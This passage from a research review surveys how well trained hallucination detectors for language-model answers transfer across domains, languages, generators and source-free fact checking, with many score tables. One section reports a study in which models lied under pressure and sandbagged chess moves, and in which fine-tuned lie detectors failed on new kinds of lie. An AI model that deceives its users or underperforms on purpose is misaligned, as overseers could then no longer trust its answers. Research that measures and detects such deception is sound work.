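The data give the argument some support but don't settle it. In Itkin's experiment, the text-based detector stayed well above chance in both directions, at 0.634 and 0.744, though these scores were 10 to 21 points below its RAGTruth score. Scores for the trained classifiers in *HalluMix* ranged from below 50% to above 90%. But none of these studies tested how a text classifier and a probe transfer between the same two datasets, so differences in the data could explain why the probes look worse.

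*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods on the same questions. An NLI model had a mean AUC of 0.88, while the other five methods had 0.45 to 0.66, and its performance also dropped least between domains. But the experiment used only eight questions per domain. With four hallucinated and four correct answers, a detector that guesses has a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect AUC, so guessing would be expected to produce about one perfect AUC across the paper's 72 combinations of method, model and domain. The transfer test also moved only the threshold to a new domain, so it did not test whether a trained classifier transfers.

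### Long sources

A classifier can fail on a familiar subject if the source is longer than usual. Chen and colleagues split the TRIVIA+ test answers by source length. The figures are F1 scores.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |

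The fine-tuned classifier matches the judges on short sources, but its score falls 22 points on long ones, compared with 9 for the plain judge. If 35% of the answers with long sources are hallucinated, as in the whole dataset, the classifier does no better on them than flagging every answer, which would give an F1 of 0.52. If hallucinations are rarer there, the lower rate explains part of the fall, but it should also lower the judges' scores.

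Zimmerman and colleagues found the same tendency on biographies of people, where the average input has about 1,200 tokens. Every model was wrong more often on longer inputs, and the effect was strongest for models that can process only a few hundred tokens. The sentence that supports a claim may fall outside that limit.

Long sources are less of a problem for newer models. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80% for sources under 200 words and 75% for those of 800 words or more, although the two groups draw on slightly different datasets. Some detectors can't process sources beyond a certain length. When Chen and colleagues ran the activation-based detector ReDeEP on TRIVIA+, 14% to 22% of the answers had sources that were too long for it.

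### Other languages

LettuceDetect's encoder was trained mainly on English text, so Rykov and colleagues consider it unsuitable for direct use in other languages. The usual replacement is a multilingual encoder such as mmBERT. It must still be trained on labelled hallucinations, and most human-labelled examples are in English.

Producing labelled examples in other languages by machine translation takes little computing. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) describes translating RAGTruth with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, in about 12 hours per language on a single graphics processor. Verdha (2025), in *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications*, trained a German classifier on such a translation. It reached a response-level F1 of 75%, better than a prompted GPT-4-mini, compared with 79% for LettuceDetect-large in English.

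A translated dataset has two weaknesses. The translation must keep each error and its markers in place, which is easy for a wrong number but hard for a subtle shift in meaning. If the translator removes the error, the label becomes wrong. The answers were also first written in English, so a test on the German versions doesn't show how the classifier handles mistakes that a model makes when it writes in German.

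*"AGI" team at SHROOM-CAP* (2025), an entry in a multilingual competition, compared three ways to train the encoder XLM-RoBERTa. Merging several existing datasets worked better than translating training data into the target languages or translating everything into English. With translation into English, F1 for factual errors ranged from 0.26 to 0.60 across languages.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, avoided translation by making errors directly in each language. They started from questions about Wikipedia articles, each with a correct answer copied from the article. GPT-5-mini rewrote the answer with a wrong fact, date or number and listed the characters it had changed. This gave 5,000 hallucinated answers in each of 215 languages, and they trained classifiers for 30 European ones. They chose the classifiers' encoder by comparing three on Danish and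 German. The figures are F1 scores for unsupported tokens.

| Encoder | Danish | German |
|---|---|---|
| mmBERT-small, 140 million weights | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| EuroBERT, 210 million weights | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Ettin, 17 million weights | 0.66 | 0.73 |

mmBERT's scores are high, but they measure how well it finds induced errors. Because the correct answers are copied from the article, wording that isn't in the article is a strong hint that an answer is wrong. A real model's correct answer would often be worded differently from the article, and the classifier might flag that wording.

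This matters for the study's main finding, that models hallucinate more in smaller languages. The classifiers found an error in 60% of the Icelandic answers from the smallest model tested, and in 18% to 27% of those from the four larger ones. For English, the larger models' rates were 1% to 3%. Models probably do hallucinate more in Icelandic, but Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates in smaller languages. In Danish, the classifier flagged 7% to 8% of the larger models' tokens, but it mislabelled about 10% of tokens in its own test, so much of what it flagged could be correct. Having people label a few hundred Icelandic and Danish answers would show how large the error is.

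### What improves transfer

Zimmerman and colleagues tested the main remedies together for a bank, a credit union, a telecoms provider and a financial software company. They took an encoder already trained on NLI, trained it further on public hallucination datasets, and added about 200 to 560 labelled sentences per company, keeping a fifth of these for testing. The table gives F1 for unsupported sentences, in percent.

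| Detector | Bank | Credit union | Telecoms | Financial software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI encoder with public and company data | 95 | 92 | 97 | 87 |
| NLI encoder (RoBERTa), no further training | 61 | 97 | 83 | 55 |
| Vectara's public detector | 83 | 85 | 81 | 70 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as judge | 80 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| Flagging every sentence | 68 | 75 | 82 | 76 |

NLI training alone gave erratic results. It produced the best score of all at the credit union, but at two other companies it did worse than flagging every answer. Vectara's detector, also trained without company data, did no better than flagging every answer at the telecoms and software companies.

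To separate the effects of public and company data, the researchers trained the same NLI encoder on each alone and on both together. With only public data, it did well on the companies' sentences, and adding company data improved the results at all four companies. With only company data, it did about as well on the companies' sentences but failed on the public datasets. A few hundred local labels can therefore be enough for one narrow use, but public data help the classifier keep working when the questions change.

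Labels from the new setting also teach a classifier what counts as a hallucination there. Between 35% and 59% of the labelled sentences made no claim that could be checked. Some, for example, offered to look into a problem. A classifier trained only on summaries and factual answers might flag these sentences because no help article supports them. Zimmerman and colleagues trained a separate classifier to remove them first. The complete system reached an F1 of 85% for unsupported sentences, compared with 60% for ChatGPT using the same three labels.

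These scores are imprecise and may be too high. The bank's test set has only about 26 sentences with something to check, so one mistake changes the result by several points. The researchers also split the data at random by label, so sentences from the same conversation could be in both the training and test sets.

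## Does it catch the errors of models it was not trained on?

When a company replaces the language model behind its chatbot, a classifier trained on the old model's answers may miss the new model's errors, even though the customers' questions and the source texts stay the same.

Generators differ in style, which matters if the classifier has learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. They also differ in how often they hallucinate and in the kinds of error they make. Shen gives two examples from RAGTruth. When asked about the phrase "do not turn off target tizen", Llama-2-13B mentioned a SIM card, which appears nowhere in the passages. When asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard, GPT-4 kept close to the passages' wording but added a step that they don't support. A classifier trained mainly on errors like Llama-2-13B's could easily miss errors like GPT-4's.

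Shen's measurements are weaker evidence than the examples. For GPT-3.5, a method based on resemblance to the source had an AUC of 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But that result is based on about 11 hallucinated answers, and the AUCs for the other five models were close to 0.5.

Human-labelled datasets also lag behind the models in use, because collecting and checking answers takes months. RAGTruth's generators date from 2023. Chen and colleagues published TRIVIA+ in 2026, but two of its three generators, Gemma-7B and Mixtral, were about two years old by then. A developer who checks GPT-6.2 Astra with a classifier trained on either dataset has to rely on examples of much older models' mistakes.

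### Old and new summarisers

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, studied this problem with an earlier generation of models. They merged nine sets of human-labelled news summaries into a collection called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest models mostly predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The newest are versions of BART, T5 and PEGASUS fine-tuned to write summaries.

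The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for five of the nine detectors. CNN/DM and XSum are two collections of news articles.

| Detector | CNN/DM, oldest | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
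| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

QAFactEval ranked first on CNN/DM summaries from the oldest models but fifth on those from the newest. A single score for all the CNN/DM summaries would have hidden this, because the oldest models wrote 70% of those in the test set.

The errors in the newer CNN/DM summaries were probably harder for any detector to find, so the fall in scores doesn't prove that the detectors had adapted too closely to old models. Four ChatGPT judges, which had no special training on old summaries, lost 16 points on average, while the other five detectors lost 10. Tang and colleagues note that the oldest summaries contained obvious faults, such as repetition. On XSum, scores did not fall in general, and six of the eight detectors with scores for both groups did slightly better on the newest summaries.

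The balance between contradictions and unsupported additions changed little from one generation of summarization models to the next. Additions made up about half of the errors in CNN/DM summaries and 70% of those in XSum summaries. However, two teams that labelled BART's XSum summaries found quite different mixtures of errors, so an apparent difference between models can also come from differences between annotators.

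### FaithBench: examples that divide the detectors

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains labelled summaries from ten newer models in eight families: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini and Command-R. To spare annotators the obvious cases, the researchers first ran five detectors on existing summaries and looked for passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, 660 summaries remained.

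The annotators could give a marked span one of three labels:

- "Unwanted" means a clear hallucination that isn't benign.
- "Benign" means that the source doesn't support the claim, but common knowledge or logic does, so a reader would accept it.
- "Questionable" means that reasonable people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A summary took the worst label of any of its spans, or "consistent" if it had none. By these labels, generators differed in the kind of error they made as well as the number. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the fourth-lowest share of summaries with unwanted hallucinations, at 49%. When benign and questionable hallucinations also counted, its share rose to 84%, the joint seventh-lowest. A classifier that flags every unsupported detail would therefore flag many more of Claude's summaries than one that tolerates true additions.

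Bao and colleagues then scored 12 detectors, counting unwanted or questionable summaries as hallucinated. HHEM is a family of classifiers from Vectara, the company that led the project.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) | Helped choose the examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 57.7 | No |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.3 | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.7 | No |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 55.0 | No |
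| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 55.0 | No |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2 | Yes |
| GPT-4 as judge | 53.5 | No |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 51.4 | Yes |
| True-NLI | 50.6 | Yes |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | 50.5 | No |
| HHEM-1 | 49.0 | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | 44.9 | Yes |

The way these examples were selected makes low scores almost inevitable, so comparing the scores with the 50% expected from guessing can make the detectors look worse than they are. Suppose two detectors are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of examples. Exactly one of them is right on each of those, so their average accuracy there is 50%, however accurate they are on other examples.

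The same applies less strictly to five detectors, because if they split three to two, either 60% or 40% of them are right. The five that helped to choose the examples averaged 51.5% on FaithBench, and the other seven averaged 53.7%. The selection probably lowered the other seven's scores too, because detectors tend to fail on the same difficult examples. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for these challenging cases.

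### The same detectors on three sets of generators

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same detectors on summaries from different periods. The AggreFact column covers only the newest group, such as BART. Some detectors judged each summary both as a whole and after a language model split it into claims. Figures are balanced accuracy, in percent.

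| Detector | Reads | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 52.6 |
| | Single claims | 73.2 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| AlignScore-large | Whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| | Single claims | 73.9 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | Whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| | Single claims | 74.3 | 73.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 62.5 |

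Small summarisation models wrote the summaries in AggreFact, while general language models wrote those in RAGTruth. Given whole summaries, HHEM scored 12 points lower on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, and AlignScore scored 20 points lower. GPT-4o scored 5 points higher, so RAGTruth's summaries were not harder for every detector. HHEM's score fell even though its training data included RAGTruth's training set.

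Splitting the summaries into claims reduced both losses to about 6 points. General language models probably wrote longer summaries, which the small classifiers judged poorly when given a whole summary at once. The performance of MiniCheck 7B, a much larger classifier, dropped by almost nothing, so a trained classifier can still work when a different model generates the text.

HHEM's results on FaithBench also show how much the selection of examples matters. Reading single claims instead of whole summaries raised its score by 14 points on FaithBench but by only 3 on RAGTruth, and lowered it by 3 on AggreFact. FaithBench's examples were chosen using verdicts from HHEM reading whole summaries, so the dataset contains many cases that confuse that version in particular. Ambiguous labels also affected scores. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in the original test and 62.5% in the test by Tamber and colleagues,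 which left out the benign and questionable summaries.

### Leaving one generator out

A cleaner test would train a classifier on some generators' answers and test it on a different generator's answers to the same kind of question. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* comes close, although the errors it covers are mistakes in mathematical reasoning and language models supplied the labels. The researchers trained a detector only on solutions by GPT-4o-mini. The detector's token-level F1 on new solutions with errors was 64.6% for GPT-4o-mini but 41.4% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. It did well on solutions by Claude-3.5-Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B.

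When the researchers added Gemini's maths solutions to the training data, along with examples of code, F1 on Gemini's solutions rose only to 42.5%, so unfamiliarity with Gemini's errors probably doesn't fully explain the low score. Those errors may be harder to find, or they may take up fewer words, which would lower F1 even if the detector worked equally well.

Evidence from probes is more encouraging. In an experiment in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), one model read another model's answer and a probe examined the reading model's activations. The probe works much like a text classifier here, because the detector receives only the generator's text. Across five models, the probe's AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on text from the model it had trained on.

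Transfer is much harder when the probe has to read the new generator's own activations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on two families of models and tested them on a third. Four existing methods had average AUCs of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The same position in two models' lists of activations can carry unrelated information, so what a probe learns from one model may be meaningless in another. CHORD's method instead uses relations between activations in different layers, words and blocks of numbers, and reaches an AUC of about 0.80. A text classifier doesn't have this problem, because every generator writes in the same language.

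None of these experiments trains a text classifier on RAGTruth and then tests it on human-labelled answers from a 2025 or 2026 model. HHEM's results on FaithBench come closest, but HHEM also had other training data, the generators date from 2024 or earlier, and the selection distorts the scores. For detectors that combine measures of a model's uncertainty, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) describes training on one model's answers and using the detector on another's as unexplored.

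In the first part of the missing experiment, researchers could train a classifier on answers from five of RAGTruth's six generators and test it on answers from the sixth, repeating this for each generator. To tell whether errors were missed because they were unfamiliar or because they were difficult, they would compare each result with that of a classifier trained on the same number of answers from all six. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be imprecise because the test set contains few of their hallucinated answers. In the second part, the researchers could have current models answer RAGTruth's test questions and pay people to label the answers.

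### Errors from real conversations

Datasets such as RAGTruth use questions and prompts that researchers chose, and these may produce different errors from the ones users meet. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* introduced AuthenHallu to avoid this. Its 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two answers, come from a collection of a million chats with 25 models between April and August 2023. The researchers grouped the questions by topic and took the most typical ones from each group. They left out stories and computer code because these are hard to judge objectively.

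The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31%. The rate was 60% both for maths questions and for questions about dates and times. Of the 251 errors, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 conflicted with the user's request and 9 were inconsistent with the conversation or with themselves.

This mixture is very different from RAGTruth's. Most of the errors are factual, and a classifier that needs a source text has nothing to compare them with. Some wouldn't count as hallucinations in RAGTruth. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model explained what amphetamines are. The annotators labelled this answer as a conflict with the request.

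AuthenHallu therefore shows that RAGTruth covers only part of what goes wrong in ordinary chats. It doesn't show whether RAGTruth's errors resemble those of a real RAG system. The researchers tested six language models as judges, but no trained classifier. The best model reached an F1 of 64%, compared with 48% for flagging every answer. The labels are also uncertain, since three annotators agreed only moderately on the first half of the data (kappa = 0.59) and one person labelled the second half alone.

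### A parallel from lie detection

Research on lies gives another reason to test classifiers on unfamiliar errors. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, defines a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false. A model that hallucinates may simply be mistaken. To find lies, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role, and checked whether the two answers contradicted each other.

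They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied. On kinds of lie that were in the training data, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on more kinds of lie didn't help. The detectors transferred best between situations that looked alike. For example, training on false denials of one ability helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

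Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned surface features of each situation. A hallucination classifier can make the same mistake, but when it checks faithfulness, it has the advantage of a source to compare the answer with, whereas a transcript may contain no evidence of what the model believed.

### Using old labels for new models

Even a classifier that transfers perfectly becomes less useful as generators improve, because its precision falls as errors become rarer. If SOPO kept its catch rate and false-alarm rate on RAGTruth, only about 22% of its flags would be correct for a model that hallucinated in 2% of its answers.

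Tang and colleagues proposed "living" benchmarks, to which researchers would keep adding labelled summaries from new models. That becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. Tamber and colleagues made further use of existing labels by showing an LLM judge nine labelled summaries of an article, each by a different model, and asking it to judge a tenth model's summary of the same article. With these examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, compared with 63% to 69% when it judged whole summaries without them.

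The labelled summaries probably help because different models make mistakes on the same passages. The method can't check an answer about an article with no labelled summaries, but it suits a fixed test that a company runs on each new generator. All ten models in the experiment were available in 2024, so it is unclear how well their mistakes predict those of a 2026 model.

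## Can it judge truth without a source text?

When a chatbot answers without a source text, a classifier can judge only whether the answer is factually correct. Unless the classifier learned the relevant fact in training, its verdict is a guess based on the answer's wording.

Suppose a user asks for Mia Holdner's birthday, and one model answers "1 April" and another "2 April". If a source gives the date, the classifier only has to check each answer against it. Without a source, it has only the two answers, which differ by a single digit, and neither digit looks more truthful. A classifier that never saw this birthday in training will pick the right answer half the time. Training on other people's birthdays wouldn't help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that birthdays follow no pattern and that every right date has 364 wrong alternatives.

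The same paper relates a language model's errors in writing to its errors in checking. The model serves as a classifier by calling a statement valid if it gives that statement a high enough probability. The test is an even mix of true statements and random errors. For a model fresh from pretraining, and where wrong statements far outnumber right ones, the result is roughly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in checking

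A model that gets 20% of birthdays wrong when writing would therefore misjudge at most about 10% of the statements in the mix. But a real generator's errors are statements to which a language model gave a high probability, so a classifier with similar training will probably miss them more often than it would miss random errors.

*RAGognizer* reports how existing detectors cope without a source. The questions concern popular Wikipedia subjects, and the figures are AUCs.

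| Detector | With a source | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.97 | 0.31 |

Developers trained these classifiers to compare texts, so it is not surprising that their performance falls steeply without a source. LettuceDetect did worse than guessing, which means that the cues it used instead tended to mislead it. The best of the 12 detectors, a probe, reached only 0.72 without a source.

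### The TruthfulQA judge

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) trained an early and widely used classifier for this task. Their benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 falsely answered that you may develop arthritis.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, which they called GPT-judge, to avoid labelling every new model's answers by hand. It reads a question and an answer and outputs "true" or "false". They trained it on 6,900 reference answers they had written and about 15,500 model answers they had labelled, roughly 27 answers per question in total. An answer that asserts nothing, such as "No comment", counted as true.

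GPT-judge was trained on answers from three families of models and tested on answers from the fourth, to see how well it judges unfamiliar generators. It was also tested on a person's answers. The table gives selected results as accuracy in percent. The middle column shows a simpler method, which checks whether an answer is more similar to a true or a false reference answer.

| Answers from | Calling everything false | Similarity to reference answers | GPT-judge |
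|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 79.6 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| The same, prompted for long answers | 64.3 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-Neo, smallest version | 56.4 | 61.4 | 83.1 |
| UnifiedQA, largest version | 46.1 | 70.5 | 91.1 |
| A person | 6 | 72.1 | 89.5 |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy range of 90% to 96%, but the full results go as low as 80%. On the person's answers, 94% of which were true, a program that labelled every answer true would have scored higher than GPT-judge.

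The bigger problem is that GPT-judge was tested on the same questions it was trained on. Lin and colleagues included all 817 in the training data because they needed the classifier only for this benchmark. When it classified a new model's answer about knuckles, it had already been trained on many labelled answers to the same question. It only had to recognise a known falsehood in new words, which is a kind of comparison with a memorised source. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on questions outside the benchmark.

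An answer's wording may also help a classifier. Lin and colleagues print eight example questions, each with a false answer from GPT-3 and a true reference answer. Five of the true answers contain a negative word such as "no" or "nothing", but only one of the false ones does. A program that accepted answers with a negative word and flagged the rest would be right on 12 of the 16, without any knowledge of the topics. A trained classifier could learn this pattern, though eight chosen examples can't show how common it is in the whole benchmark.

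Researchers kept using the judge after GPT-3 was out of date. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes rebuilding it from the released data to score new models. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) describes similar judges trained for other languages. The best was a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which agreed with human labels much more closely than the benchmark's multiple-choice score did. The judges trained to detect uninformative answers often failed to find any. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), general models prompted to judge answers without this training diverged from human verdicts on TruthfulQA, unlike on two ordinary quiz datasets. A judge trained on TruthfulQA's questions is thus reasonable for scoring answers to those questions, but this evidence doesn't show that it works on others.

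### HDM-2: a second check for common knowledge

A faithfulness classifier may flag a harmless true statement, such as that the Louvre is in Paris, because the source doesn't mention it. Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025), in *HalluciNot*, describe HDM-2, a detector from the company AIMon Labs that tries to avoid such false alarms with two checks:

1. The context check compares the answer with the source and scores each word. Sentences with high scores go on to the next step.
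2. The common-knowledge check judges whether those sentences contradict widely known facts.

Both checks build on Qwen-2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. For the second, Paudel and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the activations of its 25th layer, the layer that worked best on validation data. This probe can check any model's text because it uses Qwen's activations rather than those of the model that wrote the text. The method relies on the assumption that large models trained on similar text all store the same common facts.

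The context check was trained on RAGTruth and a new dataset, HDMBench. To build HDMBench, the team had language models answer questions about some 50,000 documents and sometimes told them to include subtle hallucinations. DeepSeek R1, a large language model, then labelled each sentence as supported by the source, supported by general knowledge or hallucinated, and people checked a subset. On RAGTruth, HDM-2 has a response-level F1 of 85.0%, matching the best classifiers of 2026.

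The common-knowledge check was trained on HDMBench, TruthfulQA and True/False, which is a set of short statements such as "X is a city in Y". The other two models had no special training. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Test set | HDM-2 | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/False | 87.3 | 92.1 | 64.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 80.4 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| HDMBench | 71.7 | 67.1 | 59.7 |

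GPT-4o's score on TruthfulQA is no better than guessing, and the prompt is a likely reason. GPT-4o had to judge whether a sentence was a well-known fact and answer "Incorrect" if it was obscure or disputed. A true answer that contradicts a popular belief could easily fail that test. HDM-2 had trained on other TruthfulQA examples. If some of those were answers to the test questions, its score of 80.4% has the same weakness as GPT-judge's scores.

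Training on True/False may also leave a detector unable to judge negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, and an earlier probe built on this kind of data was trained that way. HDM-2's other training data may correct this problem, and a test on negated statements would show whether it does.

In *RAGognizer*'s comparison, HDM-2's AUC fell from 0.97 with a source to 0.59 without one. If the lower score came from HDM-2's context check, it doesn't measure the common-knowledge check. Otherwise, it suggests that the common-knowledge check adds little, even for popular subjects.

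### HalluScoring 2026: new questions, no search

A recent competition provides a better test because its test questions were new to the classifiers. In *Halluscoring 2026*, Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) asked 13 teams to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. The rules banned search and retrieval and limited models to 13 billion weights.

The test answers came from HalluScore, a set of 827 questions that the organisers kept because they regularly caused models to hallucinate. Two people labelled every answer, with agreement (kappa) of at least 0.94. One part of the competition paired new questions with familiar generators, and another paired them with new generators. The figures are AUCs.

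| System | Built from | New questions | New questions and generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGLAT | Three Arabic encoders, scores averaged | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| NAMAA | One Arabic encoder | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| Organisers' best baseline | One Arabic encoder | 0.764 | 0.739 |
| Anhnamxtanh | A language model with 7 billion weights | 0.660 | 0.623 |

REGLAT and NAMAA, which read only the question and the answer, each won one part. Their scores are clearly better than guessing, but REGLAT's lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance. The encoders also beat a much larger language model, which had probably stored more facts. This suggests that the encoders relied less on knowledge than on other cues, such as the answer's wording or the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong.

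REGLAT's AUC on new questions was far below the 0.941 it reached on the development set. Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops to the test questions, since the development set also included answers from an easier dataset. Another likely cause is that some development questions also appeared in the training set. By their published counts, the training and test sets together use all 827 HalluScore questions, so the 100 in the development set must overlap with one of them, most likely the training set.

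In a separate task, systems also had to pick the correct answer from six options. Seeing the options before judging the chatbot's answer raised their average score by about 4 points on questions about Islam and 10 on general knowledge, even though the correct option wasn't marked. Anhnamxtanh won in both categories with a system that selects the option most likely to be true, then the option that best matches the chatbot's answer, and reports a hallucination if the two differ. The final step is only a comparison, but the first still depends on the model's knowledge of the fact.

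### New facts, rare facts and style

A classifier learns nothing new after its training ends. If a country then elects a new president, the classifier may flag the correct name and accept the old one. Retraining fixes this only until the facts change again, and the classifier's score doesn't show when a fact is out of date.

Rare facts are a problem even when they are old. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A classifier built on such a model starts with the same gaps, and a few thousand labelled answers can't fill them.

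In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested single claims from nine datasets. GPT-4.1, prompted without search, had an AUC of 0.995 on claims about which country a city is in, but 0.82 on claims about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The effect of rarity depends on the method. On the least-viewed subjects, scoring a claim by the probability the model assigns to it failed, while prompting a Llama model worked comparatively well.

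A detector trained on one kind of fact can still fail on another. The team's own detector, which uses activations, was trained on claims about people and things from the question dataset PopQA. Its AUC was 0.89 on new PopQA claims, better than GPT-4.1's 0.85, but only 0.57 on X-Fact, a set of claims in 25 languages.

Style can mislead a classifier in either direction. GPT-judge tended to reject true answers that were long or carefully qualified. For example, it marked one as false for explaining that the danger of swallowing powdered glass depends on the size of the particles. A classifier trained on HalluScore's labels could instead learn to accept wrong answers that sound hesitant, because the annotators did not count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model expressed uncertainty. A developer can test for both biases by rewriting the same claim in a confident and a hesitant tone and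 comparing the scores.

### Finding a source first

The usual remedy is to search for evidence and then check whether it supports the claim. The classifier is then back to comparing a claim with a text, so new or rare facts no longer have to be in its weights.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the benefit, in AUC, of giving two small language models the top five search snippets for each claim. They prompted the models rather than training them as classifiers.

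| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B, no search → search | Ministral 8B, no search → search | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Subjects not in Wikipedia | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.82 |
| AVeriTeC, claims checked by people | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.77 |
| X-Fact, 25 languages | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.73 | 0.63 |
| All nine datasets | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.84 |

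Search helped Llama on only two of the nine datasets, AVeriTeC and X-Fact. Part of the X-Fact gain may come from fewer refusals, since prompted models without search often declined to judge non-English claims. Ministral gained on more datasets. GPT-4.1 without search had the best average, but both small models beat it on X-Fact when they could search.

Search also introduces errors. A claim must make sense on its own before anyone can look it up, but a reader of "He rose to international fame" can't tell who "he" is. Vazhentsev and colleagues removed claims like this, which cut one dataset from 2,057 claims to 921. A system in actual use can't discard them, so it has to fill in the missing names and may choose the wrong ones.

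The search for evidence may miss the right page, which makes a true claim look unsupported. Suppose the search finds evidence for 90% of true claims, and the classifier recognises that evidence 95% of the time. The system then accepts about 86% of true claims. If its mistakes are independent, it flags most answers with ten claims, even when all ten are true. A separate label for "no evidence found" would distinguish missing evidence from contradictions.

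If the page is wrong, the classifier will accept an answer that repeats the mistake. In *RAGognizer*'s tests, MiniCheck's AUC was still 0.95 when the source contradicted what language models learned in training, so MiniCheck mostly followed the source.

Search is also slower. In the same experiments by Vazhentsev and colleagues, checking a claim took about 0.95 seconds with search and 0.25 seconds without it, so checking ten claims one after another would take about 9.5 seconds instead of 2.5.

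## When is it worth using instead of asking a strong language model?

To check answers against their sources, an operator can run a trained classifier or prompt a general language model to judge them. In 2024, a Llama-2-13B classifier fine-tuned by Niu and colleagues scored much higher on RAGTruth than GPT-4-turbo prompted as a judge, with an F1 of 78.7% compared to 63.4%.

GPT-4-turbo did worse because it flagged too many answers. It caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers, but its precision of 46.9% implies that it also flagged about 59% of those without hallucinations. On business overviews, its recall was 100% and its precision equalled the share of overviews with hallucinations, so it must have flagged all 900 overviews.

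By 2026, whether a trained classifier beat a prompted language model depended on the dataset. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, beat a fine-tuned Mistral-7B classifier on TRIVIA+, with an F1 of 0.694 against 0.663. On RAGTruth's questions the classifier still did better, with 0.671 against 0.617. The judge caught more of the hallucinated answers there (86% against 70%), but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. They also chose the classifier's threshold to maximise F1, which wasn't possible for the judge because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

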